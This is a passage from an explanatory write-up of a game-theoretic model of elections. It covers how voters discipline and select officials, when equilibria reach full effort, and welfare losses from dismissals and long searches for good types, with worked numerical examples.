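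If every official eventually leaves, their average reputation at removal must equal a newcomer's, 0.2, because under Bayes' rule voters never expect a reputation to rise or fall on average. If voters removed only officials who looked worse than a newcomer, the average would be below 0.2. In the example, 58 per cent of officials leave with a reputation of 0.31 and the other 42 per cent leave with reputations that average about 0.05, which gives an overall average of 0.2.

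The average could also be right if every official left with a reputation of exactly 0.2. Voters would then have learned nothing about any official from results, which is possible only under full effort, when opportunists always work.

This finding complicates the selection view of elections. Voters in the bad equilibrium keep whoever they expect to serve them better, as they should under that view, but this barely increases how often good types hold office. Good types make up 20 per cent of the pool and hold office about 22 per cent of the time, because they serve 10.8 periods on average and opportunists serve 9.8.

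Strong discipline weakens selection because an opportunist who has passed keeps working to avoid removal, so his results no longer reveal his type. Kartik and colleagues believe they are the first to identify this trade-off. Earlier writers, including Fearon, had noted a tension between punishing poor performance and selecting good types, but that tension arises from how voters use their one vote. Here, the possibility of strong incentives removes the guarantee that voters will end up with a good type.

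### Randomising and the beliefs behind the threat

The bad equilibrium requires opportunists to randomise. If politicians never randomised, every equilibrium of the model would eventually reach full effort.

Suppose that opportunist newcomers always shirk. Voters then expect effort of π0 from a newcomer. They expect more from an incumbent whose reputation is above π0, even if every opportunist with his record shirks, so they never remove him. But any equilibrium without eventual full effort requires voters to remove such incumbents, so this equilibrium must eventually reach full effort.

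Suppose instead that opportunist newcomers always work. Voters then learn nothing from a newcomer's first results, and they expect an effort of 1 from any replacement. They keep an incumbent who is certain to work. If opportunists with his record shirk, his expected effort is only π0, and voters remove him because c is less than 1 − π0. Every official they keep therefore works, and the equilibrium has full effort.

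*Learning Via Delegation*, unfinished work by Ali, an economic theorist at Penn State, models two politicians. According to Kartik and colleagues, it concentrates on pure Markov strategies for incumbents, which involve no randomising and depend on the past only through a summary of the current situation, such as voters' beliefs. Under some conditions, every equilibrium of this kind eventually reaches full effort, and some have full effort from the start. In Kartik and colleagues' own model, those two results never occur together. They attribute the difference partly to Ali's focus on pure Markov strategies.

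They see no compelling reason to exclude randomising, and add that without it some parameters might allow no equilibrium at all. This second point gives little support to the bad equilibrium, because that problem arises only when the full-effort condition fails. When the condition holds, the full-effort equilibrium always exists and involves no randomising.

A better defence is that officials and voters can appear to randomise without deliberately choosing at random. Suppose effort is slightly more burdensome in some periods than in others, for reasons voters cannot see. An opportunist who is close to indifferent will work in the easier periods and shirk in the harder ones, and to voters this will look like working with a fixed probability. Uneven turnout could likewise make voters appear to randomise, so that it is uncertain whether an official survives an early Fail.

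Restricting attention to Markov strategies also needs a justification. In his MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on reputation, Alexander Wolitzky accepts the restriction in models meant to describe a market but calls it problematic for predicting which equilibrium will occur. The restriction makes Ali's problem more manageable, but it doesn't show that voters and officials will avoid other kinds of behaviour. The bad equilibrium also comes close to meeting the restriction. Behaviour in it depends only on the official's reputation and his latest result, so voters don't need elaborate memories to sustain it.

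The more serious difficulty, as with the full-effort equilibrium, is what voters would believe after a mistake. Suppose a voter mistakenly keeps an official who has passed and then failed, and the official then passes again. Bayes' rule would raise his reputation from 0.31 to about 0.80. This is more than the 0.6 voters expect from a newcomer, so the next voter would want to keep him, and officials would have less to fear from a Fail.

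Kartik and colleagues again assume that voters would hold a low opinion of the official from then on, as their permissive definition of equilibrium allows. They reply that this definition strengthens their other main result, because when the full-effort condition fails, eventual full effort occurs in every equilibrium, including any that a stricter definition would exclude.

That is true, but it doesn't support the bad equilibrium, which needs the condition to hold. Voters will keep removing officials who fail after a Pass only if everyone believes that even a success after a second chance would prove the official an opportunist. Real voters might well conclude the opposite. The full-effort equilibrium is easier to defend when replacement is free, as in the example, because a slight modification then removes its need for such beliefs. Kartik and colleagues describe no similar modification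 for the bad equilibrium.

The bad equilibrium and the full-effort equilibrium both still exist if one patient voter makes every decision, or if voters can bring back an official they have dismissed, so neither change would determine which equilibrium occurs. With one patient voter, though, opportunists on probation in the bad equilibrium have to work with different probabilities to keep her indifferent.

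### Political norms and the choice of equilibrium

When the full-effort condition holds, two countries with the same costs, signals and supply of good types can have different long-run outcomes. Kartik and colleagues attribute the difference to political norms, meaning self-fulfilling expectations. In one country, everyone expects newcomers to work and a first failure to end a career. In the other, everyone expects newcomers to work half-heartedly, and voters forgive about three-quarters of early failures but no failure that follows a success. Neither norm requires voters to coordinate across elections, because each voter does what is best for her in the current period, given what she expects of officials.

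They describe the bad norm as "a trap of excessive turnover", but turnover need not be higher than under full effort. In the example, officials serve an average of ten periods in both equilibria, because forgiveness early in a career offsets later removals. Turnover is excessive only in that voters keep dismissing good types they would do better to retain permanently.

In the example, the overall re-election rate would not reveal which norm voters follow, because they keep 90 per cent of incumbents at each election under either one. Kartik and Van Weelden note that incumbents have a substantial advantage in the United States and other developed countries, but little advantage or even a disadvantage in developing democracies. The example's two norms would not produce such a difference. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare how voters treat the failures of new and established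 officials. Any failure ends a career under full effort, whereas under the bad norm a newcomer usually survives one and an official with a past success never does.

The model assumes that voters treat two officials with the same record alike at every date, so the norm that applies to the first official applies to all his successors. It doesn't explain where a norm comes from or how a country might move from one to another. The theorem shows only that the model's parameters don't rule out the bad equilibrium, not how likely it is.

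Neither equilibrium is better for everyone, so people have no shared interest in settling on one of them. Voters gain from full effort, but opportunists do slightly worse under it, because office is worth 0.50 to a newcomer who must always work and 0.53 to one on probation. If politicians can influence what the public expects of newcomers, the opportunists among them have a mild interest in keeping expectations low.

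Voters may be able to escape the bad norm by being slightly stricter. They would lose nothing by doing so, since they are indifferent about removing an official on probation who has failed. If they removed such officials slightly more than 24 per cent of the time, opportunists on probation would strictly prefer to work. Newcomers would then offer an effort of 1, and voters would want to remove anyone who failed, as long as they thought he might shirk if he stayed. If voters instead removed slightly fewer than 24 per cent, opportunist newcomers would stop working altogether, and incumbents who had failed would look better by comparison.

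## When incentives must be weak: selection brings lasting effort

The full-effort condition fails when signals are too poor, effort is too burdensome or officials are too impatient. Full effort from the start is then impossible, but Kartik and colleagues prove that effort still becomes permanent in every equilibrium, because voters eventually find a good type and never replace him.

They reach this result by showing that voters eventually remove every opportunist, while every good type has some chance of staying forever. Voters therefore keep drawing newcomers from the pool until one stays, and that one must be a good type. Weak incentives help voters tell the types apart from their records, because opportunists who shirk produce more Fails than good types do.

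### A search in numbers

As an example worked from the model, let p = 0.6, κ = 0.5, δ = 0.5, π0 = 0.2 and c = 0. The full-effort condition is not met, because it requires δ to be at least 1.25. In equilibrium, opportunists always shirk, and voters keep an incumbent until he has more Fails than Passes.

With these numbers, opportunists shirk in every equilibrium, because effort reduces their current payoff by more than it could add to their future payoff, whatever voters do. A period of idle office is worth 1 to an opportunist, so even the certainty of holding office for ever from the next period on would be worth only 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 to him today. Effort raises his chance of a Pass by 0.2, so it can gain him at most 0.2, but it reduces his current payoff by 0.5. Under the voters' rule above, a newcomer would gain about 0.18.

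Only good types work, so the effort voters expect from an official equals his reputation. Each Pass multiplies the odds that he is a good type by 1.5, and each Fail divides them by 1.5. An official with equal numbers of Passes and Fails has a reputation of 0.2, the same as a newcomer's. One more Fail lowers it to 1/7 (about 0.14), so voters prefer a newcomer.

Voters are indifferent about an official with equal numbers of Passes and Fails, but their rule does not depend on this. If voters lost 0.05 by replacing an official, they would keep anyone from whom they expected at least 0.15, and so would follow the same rule without ever being indifferent. Unlike the bad equilibrium under strong incentives, this equilibrium does not need special beliefs about officials whom voters keep by mistake. Bayes' rule can apply to every record, because an opportunist shirks whatever his record is.

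To find a good type's chance of staying, let x be the probability that his Fails ever outnumber his Passes, starting from equal numbers. With probability 0.4 this happens at once. With probability 0.6 he first gets a Pass, and must then lose ground twice. So

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²,

which has the solutions 2/3 and 1. The smaller one applies because his lead tends to grow, so voters never remove him with probability 1/3. For an opportunist the equation is x = 0.6 + 0.4x², and the only solution that can be a probability is 1.

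One newcomer in five is a good type and one good type in three stays, so one newcomer in 15 becomes permanent. On average, voters remove 14 officials before finding one who stays. An opportunist averages 0.2 more Fails than Passes per period, so he lasts five periods on average before his Fails exceed his Passes by one. Good types whom voters remove also last five periods on average, because every record that ends in removal has exactly one more Fail than Passes, and a good type is two-thirds as likely as an opportunist to produce any such record, whatever its length. The search therefore takes 14 × 5 = 70 periods on average.

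| Passes minus Fails | Reputation | Chance that voters ever remove a good type with this record | Chance that the incumbent stays for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 67% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 44% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 30% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 9% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1% | 92% |

No one can tell at first which official will stay for ever, because he starts with the same reputation as everyone before him. He needs about 31 periods on average to build a lead of ten Passes. The number of officials who fail before him depends heavily on luck. About half the time it is ten or fewer, but one time in eight it is thirty or more.

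The next table changes one number at a time. Opportunists still always shirk in every row.

| Change to the illustration | Officials who fail first, on average | Average length of the search, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 70 |
| Poorer signals (p = 0.55) | 26.5 | 265 |
| Better signals (p = 0.75) | 6.5 | 13 |
| Costly replacement (c = 0.15) | 5.2 | 105 |
| One good type in 100 | 299 | 1,495 |
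| One good type in 1,000 | 2,999 | 14,995 |

Costly replacement makes voters more forgiving. At c = 0.15, they replace an official only when the official has four more Fails than Passes, so they lose about a fifth of good types instead of two-thirds. But each opportunist then lasts 20 periods on average.

Better signals shorten the search considerably, but they can also make strong incentives possible again. If p rose to 0.75 and δ to 0.85, the full-effort condition would hold, and voters would no longer be guaranteed to eventually settle on a good type.

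### Why voters remove every opportunist

In the illustration, opportunists lose office because they never work. In other cases they may work part of the time, and the proof has to show that they still lose office.

An opportunist works only if he might otherwise lose his job. With δ = 0.8 and κ = 0.3, the most he can hope for if he works now is a job for life with no further effort, which makes his career worth an average of 0.94 per period. Shirking for the next 20 periods, if he were sure to survive them, would alone be worth about 0.99. He is therefore willing to work now only if 20 periods of shirking would carry at least a 5 per cent risk of removal.

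Because results are noisy, any run of results that would cost a shirking official his job can also happen to one who is working, though less often. An opportunist therefore risks removal even when he works, and this risk is at least some fixed minimum at every record with which he might work.

If voters never remove an official, his reputation must eventually settle, for the reason Cripps and colleagues gave in their study of firms. Either voters learn his type, or opportunists with his record come to behave just like good types.

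If opportunists with his record behave like good types, they work period after period, so the minimum risk keeps recurring and nobody survives it for ever. If the risk were 1 per cent in every 20 periods, only about one official in 23,000 would last 20,000 periods.

Voters may instead find out that he is an opportunist. If he still works at times, he faces the same risk. If he has given up working, voters expect almost nothing from him, while replacing him is worth at least π0 − c to them, so they remove him if c is below π0. Like Cripps and colleagues' ordinary firm, he can't make voters certain that he is a good type.

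This part of the argument holds whether or not strong incentives are possible, but it gives no useful limit on how long an opportunist can last. The proof only requires the minimum risk to be above zero. With the numbers above and p = 0.9, the minimum risk it guarantees over 20 periods is less than one in a hundred billion billion.

### Why some good types stay for ever

When the full-effort condition fails and voters lose nothing by replacing an incumbent (c = 0), newcomers must sometimes shirk, because an equilibrium in which they always worked would have full effort. Voters' payoff from replacing an incumbent, u0 − c, is therefore below 1, as it always is when c > 0. An incumbent whose reputation is above u0 − c is safe, because voters would keep him even if every opportunist with his record shirked. In the illustration, any reputation above 0.2 is safe.

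Under the bad norm of the previous section, a good type never builds a high enough reputation, because his reputation sticks at 0.31 while voters expect 0.6 from a newcomer. Kartik and colleagues prove that reputations cannot get stuck like this when the condition fails, because nobody can keep an opportunist working long enough.

Raising δ in the illustration from 0.5 to 0.9 shows why. The condition still fails, but the future now matters enough for opportunists to work sometimes. If voters kept officials whose Passes at least equalled their Fails, and opportunists planned never to work, a newcomer would gain 0.83 by working once, more than the 0.5 he loses by making the effort.

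Working for one period lowers the official's payoff by 0.05, measured in average per-period units. Effort raises his chance of a Pass by 0.2, so for him to be willing to work, his position after a Pass must be worth at least 0.05/(0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.28, more than his position after a Fail. He fails four times in ten even when he works hard, so each Pass must leave him better off than he was before it to make up for what he loses after those Fails.

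An opportunist works only if his position is worth at least 0.20. The minimum needed to keep him working rises with each Pass in a row, to 0.28, 0.36, 0.46, 0.57, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.96. To get him to work an eighth time, voters would have to offer him a position worth 1.13 for the next Pass, but even a job for life with no work is worth only 1. After at most seven Passes in a row, he therefore reaches a period in which he is certain to shirk. Acharya and colleagues' optimal plan has the same problem, because officials who succeed must become more and more secure until they have no reason to work. Under the full-effort condition, the reward need not grow. In the previous section's performance test, an official's position is worth 0.5 after every Pass.

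Some officials reach any reputation short of certainty. To see why, suppose that reputations had a ceiling below 1. If an official's reputation were just under it, a Pass could hardly raise it further, so opportunists with his record would have to be almost certain to work. But then voters would learn very little from his results, and his reputation would stay close to the ceiling over the next few periods. Within a few Passes he would reach the period in which an opportunist is certain to shirk. A Pass in that period is good evidence that he is not an opportunist, and it would raise his reputation above the ceiling, so no such ceiling can exist.

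Some of these officials will later fall back, but not all. Suppose that officials are safe above 0.6 and that one has reached 0.9. If q is the chance that he never falls back to 0.6, his long-run reputation averages at most q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.6. Voters' expectation of it must equal his present reputation of 0.9, so q is at least 0.75. The same reasoning provides a check on the illustration, where a newcomer's reputation starts at 0.2 and ends either at 1/7, when voters remove him, or at 1. The average is 0.2 only if one newcomer in 15 ends at 1.

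Since opportunists are always replaced eventually, an official who never falls back must be a good type. Every newcomer has the same chance of becoming such an official, and the voter can try as many newcomers as needed, so the voter eventually finds one with probability one. Over time, the voter's expected payoff in each period approaches the first best, even after subtracting replacement costs. Anesi and Buisseret show that the voter can come close to the best payoff in some equilibrium, whereas this long-run result holds in every equilibrium of Kartik and colleagues' model and doesn't require patient officials.

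### Newcomers who almost never work

Voters can select well even when newcomers are an unattractive alternative. Kartik and colleagues find that when the full-effort condition fails, good types are rare enough, and replacement costs are low enough, voters expect close to zero effort from a newcomer in every equilibrium.

The limit of seven Passes explains why. Keep p = 0.6, κ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that opportunist newcomers work at least some of the time. An opportunist who passes every time reaches, within seven Passes, a record at which he is certain to shirk. Voters must sometimes keep an official with that record, or he would have had no reason to work for his latest Pass. But only a good type would work at that record, so the chance that voters get work from him is just his reputation, the probability that he is a good type. Each Pass multiplies the odds that he is a good type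 by at most 1.5, so seven Passes multiply them by at most about 17. If good types are rare, his reputation is still low, and voters would keep him only if they also expected little from a newcomer.

| Share of good types in the pool | Most effort voters can expect from a newcomer (c = 0) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 |

Actual effort in the example may be lower than these upper bounds. A replacement cost raises each bound by at most c. The bounds would not apply if the full-effort condition held, because an opportunist could then keep working after every Pass. Voters could therefore expect a lot from newcomers even if hardly any were good types.

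Selection still works because an opportunist's reputation eventually falls below even this low standard. Suppose that one newcomer in a thousand is a good type and that opportunists always shirk, as they do when δ = 0.5. The voter then expects an effort of 0.001 from a newcomer and 0.00067 from an incumbent with one more Fail than Passes. If replacement is free, this small difference gives her a reason to switch. If replacement has a small cost, she waits for a few more Fails, until she expects almost nothing from the incumbent.

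This is a weak success for voters living through the search, who would spend about 15,000 periods on average looking for an official to keep, as the earlier table shows. Low expectations of newcomers do not prevent the search from ending, but the scarcity of good types that lowers those expectations also makes the search very long.

### Changing the assumptions

Kartik and colleagues report that without any good types, no equilibrium reaches eventual full effort when the condition fails. Permanent effort would have to come from opportunists, whom no threat can keep working. The result therefore changes abruptly when the share of good types falls to zero. A share of one in a million is enough for selection to succeed eventually, as long as c is smaller still, but in the illustration the search would take about 15 million periods.

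The result still holds when some politicians are bad types, who shirk whatever the incentives. Kartik and colleagues argue that voters eventually remove bad types for the same reasons they remove opportunists, and that every equilibrium still ends with a good type in office, provided replacement costs are low enough for the new mix of politicians. In the illustration, opportunists already behave exactly like bad types, so if half of them were bad types instead, the search would still take 70 periods.

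Kartik and colleagues note that the argument for selection also holds if good types work with a probability below 1, but the benefit to voters shrinks accordingly. If good types worked nine periods in ten, voters would eventually settle on an official who shirked one period in ten for ever. Even successful selection would then fall short of eventual full effort as the model defines it.

Kartik and colleagues consider it a reasonable conjecture that the guarantee survives if voters can bring back former officials, but they have no proof. The alternative to an incumbent would then vary between elections, depending on which former officials were available and how each would behave on returning. An official might also fear removal less if he could hope to come back. In the illustration, allowing officials to return makes no difference. Voters dismiss officials at a reputation of 1/7, so they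 would always prefer a newcomer at 0.2, and no prospect of returning could make opportunists work.

A finite pool raises the same difficulty, since voters who had tried everyone would have to return somebody to office. The pool might also contain no good types. If a country had only ten politicians, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being a good type, the chance of having none would be 11 per cent. Selection could be certain to succeed only if the pool were sure to contain a good type, but then the politicians' types would no longer be independent of one another. Kartik and colleagues leave this case unsolved.

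Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, study learning without incentives. A forward-looking chooser picks one option each period and learns about it from the results, as a gambler might learn about slot machines. The number of options can be finite or infinite, and the chooser may return to one tried earlier. They prove that any option an optimal strategy selects has a positive chance of remaining the right choice for ever. Slot machines pay out the same however the gambler treats them, and the opportunists in the illustration likewise shirk whatever voters do. But under the bad norm, no official lasts for ever, because opportunists adjust their effort to the treatment they expect. This adjustment seems to be the source of the difficulty. The unsolved cases are those in which opportunists work some of the time and voters can return to officials they have already tried.

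## How far welfare falls short of the first best

Voters' welfare can fall short of the first best because voters have to dismiss unlucky officials, newcomers keep shirking, a good type takes a long time to find, or good officials die or retire. Kartik and colleagues identify which of these problems can last forever but do not quantify them. The numerical examples below are illustrative calculations from their model, not estimates for any real country.

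### Dismissing officials who did nothing wrong

Under full effort, voters lose only what they spend on replacing officials. If p = 0.9 and they remove an official at his first Fail, they replace one official every ten periods on average and lose 0.1c per period. With c = 0.05 this is 0.005, so they get 99.5 per cent of the first best. Poorer signals raise the loss, because officials who work then fail more often. At p = 0.6 the loss per period is 0.4c, or 0.02.

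Voters may not need to dismiss so many officials. Let κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.8, with p = 0.9 as before. Suppose that a Fail puts an official on probation for three periods, and that voters remove him only if he fails again in that time. Otherwise they treat his record as clean. For an opportunist who always works, office is then worth an average of 0.66 per period while his record is clean and 0.56 just after a Fail. He is willing to work if the gap between these values is at least 0.094, and it is 0.100. On probation he has more to lose, so he works then too. Voters enforce this rule for the same reason they enforce the stricter one.

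Careers then last about 47 periods instead of ten, and the loss falls from 0.1c to about 0.02c. There isn't much room for further leniency of this kind, because if probation lasted only two periods, the gap would be 0.081 and opportunists with clean records would shirk.

### Newcomers who shirk again and again

Voters lose more in the bad equilibrium under strong incentives. In the earlier example (p = 0.9, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.8, π0 = 0.2 and c = 0), opportunist newcomers work half the time. Officials stay on probation until their first Pass, then work in every period until a Fail ends their careers.

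To find average effort in the long run, start with a period in which the official has not yet had a Pass. Voters expect an effort of 0.6 from him, so the chance of a Pass is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A Pass brings ten periods of certain effort on average. For each period of probation there are therefore 5.8 periods of full effort, and the long-run average is

(0.6 + 5.8)/(1 + 5.8) ≈ 0.94.

It makes no difference how often voters remove officials on probation, because a newcomer offers the same expected effort as the official he replaces. With c = 0.05, voters would get about 0.93 after replacement costs, compared with 0.995 under full effort.

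Opportunist newcomers work at least 27 per cent of the time here. At that minimum, expected effort during probation is 0.42 and the chance of a Pass is 0.43. The average is then (0.42 + 4.3)/(1 + 4.3), or about 0.89.

These losses are modest mainly because good signals let a working official stay for ten periods. Suppose that p = 0.6, κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.95, which only just satisfies the full-effort condition. An official who has passed then lasts only 2.5 periods on average before he loses office through bad luck, so voters get newcomers much more often. Average effort is about 0.83 if opportunist newcomers work half the time, and 0.66 if they work about 8 per cent of the time, the lowest initial effort that the construction allows.

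Kartik and colleagues built this equilibrium to show that shirking can recur forever. They did not look for the worst equilibrium, so others could leave voters even worse off.

### The price of a long search

When the full-effort condition fails, voters approach the first best in the long run, but only after finding a good type. In the example of the previous section (p = 0.6, κ = 0.5, δ = 0.5, π0 = 0.2 and c = 0), they remove 14 officials on average before they find one who stays. About 12 of these are opportunists, who never work, and the other two are good types with bad luck. Each opportunist serves five periods on average, so voters lose about 60 periods of effort during the search. This loss has no effect on average welfare over an infinite future, but it matters a great deal to the people who live through it.

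One way to weight effort in future periods is to give society its own discount factor, β. With β = 0.95, effort about 14 periods from now counts half as much as effort today.

Let g be the present value of receiving 1 at the moment when voters remove a good type, counting zero if they never do. The previous section's equation for his chance of removal, with each period discounted, becomes

g = 0.95(0.4 + 0.6g²),

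which gives g ≈ 0.557. For an opportunist the same quantity, h, satisfies h = 0.95(0.6 + 0.4h²) and is about 0.835. A good newcomer supplies a share 1 − g of the value of permanent effort before he leaves, an opportunist supplies nothing, and after either departure the search begins again. Writing W for the present value of effort as a share of the first best,

W = 0.2(1 − g) + (0.2g + 0.8h)W.

The solution is W ≈ 0.40. If voters kept the first official forever, whoever he was, W would be 0.2. Selection therefore doubles the value of effort, but W is still 60 per cent below the first best, even though the long-run outcome is perfect.

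The next table varies the example in the same way as the earlier table on search length. It leaves out replacement costs, which would lower the fourth row slightly.

| Change to the example | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Poorer signals (p = 0.55) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Better signals (p = 0.75) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Costly replacement (c = 0.15) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
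| One good type in 100 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

Every row reaches 1 in the long run. But with one good type in a hundred, even a society that gives half weight to events almost 700 periods away gets less than half of first-best welfare.

A comparison that changes only officials' patience, δ, suggests that weak incentives do not make voters safer, even though the main theorem guarantees the good outcome only when incentives are weak. Let p = 0.75, κ = 0.5, π0 = 0.2 and c = 0. The full-effort condition then requires δ to be at least 0.80, so it fails if δ = 0.5 and holds if δ = 0.85.

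| | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient officials (δ = 0.5), selection certain | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Patient officials (δ = 0.85), bad equilibrium, opportunist newcomers work half the time | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Patient officials, bad equilibrium with the lowest initial effort | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

At β = 0.95, voters do better with patient officials even in the bad equilibrium, and in the full-effort equilibrium their payoff would be 1. At β = 0.99, the guarantee gives voters slightly more than the milder of the two bad outcomes. A long-run guarantee can thus coexist with large losses, and an equilibrium that never settles down can be better for voters.

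### Officials who die or retire

So far, voters who found a good type could keep him for ever. Kartik and colleagues also consider officials who leave for other reasons with probability 1 − ρ each period, which lowers their effective discount factor to δρ.

If the full-effort condition holds at δρ, every official still exerts full effort while in office. Voters can expect the same effort whether a Fail or illness ends an official's career, but they face more turnover. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, an official leaves with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145 each period, so if each change of official lowers welfare by c, the expected loss per period rises from 0.1c to 0.145c.

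If the condition fails at δρ, no equilibrium has even eventual full effort. Lasting effort would require a good type who stays for ever, but every official eventually leaves. Voters therefore face an endless series of new careers, and opportunists must shirk at some point in those careers, since otherwise the equilibrium would have full effort. A small risk of exit can thus remove both ways of reaching permanent effort, because it can make opportunists too impatient for a performance test to work and it guarantees that any good type will eventually leave.

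How much this costs depends on how long good officials stay compared with the length of the search. In the weak-incentive example, hold δρ at 0.5, so that opportunists still always shirk and voters still remove anyone with more Fails than Passes. The share of time with a good type in office is

0.2G/(0.2G + 0.8B),

where G and B are the average numbers of periods that good types and opportunists serve. To find G, let x be the chance that voters remove a good type before he leaves for another reason. This x satisfies x = ρ(0.4 + 0.6x²), the equation for g with ρ in place of β. He leaves for other reasons with probability 1 − x in all, at a rate of 1 − ρ for each period served, so G = (1 − x)/(1 − ρ). The calculation for B is similar.

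| Chance of surviving each period (ρ) | Periods served by a good type | Periods served by an opportunist | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 3.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 36 | 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 337 | 4.9 | 0.94 |

The effort figures match those in the first row of the earlier table, where β took the place of ρ. A 5 per cent risk of losing a good official each period reduces his value to voters as much as discounting the future at 5 per cent does.

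Kartik and colleagues prove that average effort approaches 1 in every equilibrium as ρ approaches 1 with δρ held fixed. The equilibria stay the same, because short-lived voters do not care when the official will retire and officials care only about δρ. Average effort rises because good types stay longer once voters have found them.

Mathematically, this shows that selection remains powerful, but real careers are much shorter than the limit assumes. If a period is a year, ρ = 0.99 means that an official whom voters never removed would serve for 100 years on average. An average of ten or twenty years is more realistic and corresponds to the first two rows of the table, where effort is well under half of the first best. Better signals would help considerably, because voters could then recognise a good type early in his career.

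### Elections run like a statistical test

Anesi and Buisseret find that voters can come arbitrarily close to their best possible payoff, disputing the view that welfare shortfalls reflect the limits of elections, as scholars have often argued. That benchmark is more demanding than constant effort. The University of Luxembourg's *Making Elections Work with Prof. Vincent Anesi* (2021) describes it as what voters would obtain if they could see politicians' actions and characteristics perfectly and commit to richer contracts, including monetary rewards and punishments.

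Besides near-perfect patience, two other conditions must hold. Politicians' types must keep changing, with each type able to eventually become any other. There must also be some set of money payments that would be enough to produce the first best if voters could make them.

Voters can't make those payments, so Anesi and Buisseret turn them into chances of holding office. They divide time into long blocks. Within each block, candidates report their current types and the officeholder chooses his effort. Each candidate's score is the average payment that his reports and results would have earned him. The payments are set so that a candidate who tells the truth and works as voters wish can expect a score of zero. A candidate's score slightly raises or lowers his chance of election in the next block. If the score is too far from zero in either direction, he becomes ineligible for a fixed number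 of blocks.

In a long enough block, luck averages out. A candidate who reports honestly and works hard almost always has a score near zero, whatever his rivals do, so he can secure nearly all of his intended payoff. A candidate who often lies or shirks risks a ban. If the ban is long enough, even a small risk of it outweighs what he could gain by cheating. Anesi and Buisseret prove that under these rules, in every equilibrium among the candidates, they behave as voters want in almost every period.

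Long bans also threaten honest candidates, who fail the test occasionally through bad luck. Let γ be the chance of this in each block and λ the number of blocks that a ban lasts. In the limit of perfect patience, the payoff that an honest candidate can be sure of shrinks roughly by the factor

1/(1 + γλ).

With bans of 100 blocks, he can be sure of only half of what the scheme promises if the chance of an undeserved ban is 1 per cent, and 99 per cent of it if the chance is one in 10,000.

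Reducing the chance of error that far takes a lot of data. In a simplified example, suppose a working official passes 90 per cent of the time and voters accept any pass rate between 85 and 95 per cent. The block must then last about 545 periods to reduce a working official's chance of falling outside that range to one in 10,000. An official with δ = 0.99 gives events 545 periods away about 0.4 per cent of the weight of events today, so he would hardly care about the next block. At δ = 0.9999 the weight is about 95 per cent. The theorem therefore has to let δ approach 1. By contrast, the performance test for the same signals needs a discount factor of only 0.36 when κ = 0.3.

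The more serious objection is that voters would have to coordinate. They would have to agree on when a block begins, how to score each candidate and who is banned, and then vote accordingly even when a banned candidate looks best for the coming term. Millions of voters acting separately have little reason to follow such a plan. The scoring and the bans could be written into law, but voters would then be able to commit in advance, and the theorem was meant to hold without commitment.

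The University of Luxembourg reports that the researchers blame failures of accountability on how people use elections, not on limits in the mechanism. The theorem supports the narrower claim that a vote to keep or replace officials can, in principle, give them enough incentive to work. It gives little reason to expect that any electorate could vote this way, and welfare is close to the first best in an equilibrium that voters and politicians would first have to reach.

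### One patient voter

In the weak-incentive example with free replacement, a single long-lived voter does only as well as a series of short-lived ones, even though she is patient and has no coordination problem. Opportunists shirk whatever she does, so all she can do is look for a good type. An incumbent is worth more to her the better his reputation, and a newcomer's reputation is 0.2, so she removes anyone whose reputation falls below 0.2, as a short-lived voter would. With a discount factor of 0.95 she gets the same 0.40, and no other rule for keeping and removing officials would give her more. The loss comes from slow learning, and short-sighted voting doesn't add to it.

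Patience helps when replacement is costly. With c = 0.15, a short-lived voter replaces an official only once he has four more Fails than Passes, because she weighs the whole cost against one period of better effort. A patient voter can expect the benefit to last, so she replaces him as soon as he has one more Fail than Passes. At a discount factor of 0.95, this raises the value of effort, net of replacement costs, from about 0.30 to 0.38.

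These examples are easy because opportunists never respond to the voter. The general answer is unknown when opportunists sometimes respond. Kartik and colleagues show that if the full-effort condition fails, full effort remains impossible with a patient voter. But they can't determine whether eventual full effort occurs in every equilibrium, or even in any.

Their proof for short-lived voters is that if a voter is willing to keep an official at a record where every opportunist shirks, it can only be because he might be a good type, so she will certainly keep someone with a better reputation. A patient voter also considers how officials will behave later. She may prefer to dismiss the official with the better reputation if she expects opportunists with that reputation to shirk for a long time and those with the worse one to return to work soon.

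An official could thus lose his job because of a good result. If so, reputations might never rise close to certainty, and she might eventually remove every good type. Kartik and colleagues cannot rule out such an equilibrium with their argument, but they do not show that one exists. They compare this difficulty to one in reputation models with two long-lived players who cannot replace each other, where the possible payoffs are also hard to narrow down.

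### When replacing officials costs too much

In all these calculations, c is below π0. In the equilibria mentioned earlier from Myerson's *Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy* (2006), replacement is expensive and voters never remove anyone.

Voters lose far more from this kind of failure than from the bad equilibrium under strong incentives. With short-lived voters, π0 = 0.2 and c = 0.25, suppose that opportunists always shirk and that voters keep whoever takes office first. With probability 0.2 that official is a good type and works forever; otherwise voters never get any effort. Expected effort is therefore 0.2 in every period, compared with 0.94 in the main example of endless dismissals.

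Myerson's own voter is forward-looking and sees directly whether a leader has worked, so a modest cost should not stop her. If opportunists always shirk, replacing one brings a good type with probability π0, and permanent effort is worth 1/(1 − δV) periods of effort to her, where δV is her discount factor. She gives up on replacement only if

c > π0/(1 − δV).

For a short-lived voter, δV is zero and the limit is π0. With π0 = 0.2 and δV = 0.95, the limit is 4, so the voter is trapped only if a change of leader loses them as much as four periods of effort are worth. If only one newcomer in a hundred is a good type, the limit at the same δV is 0.2, and even a patient voter can be trapped.

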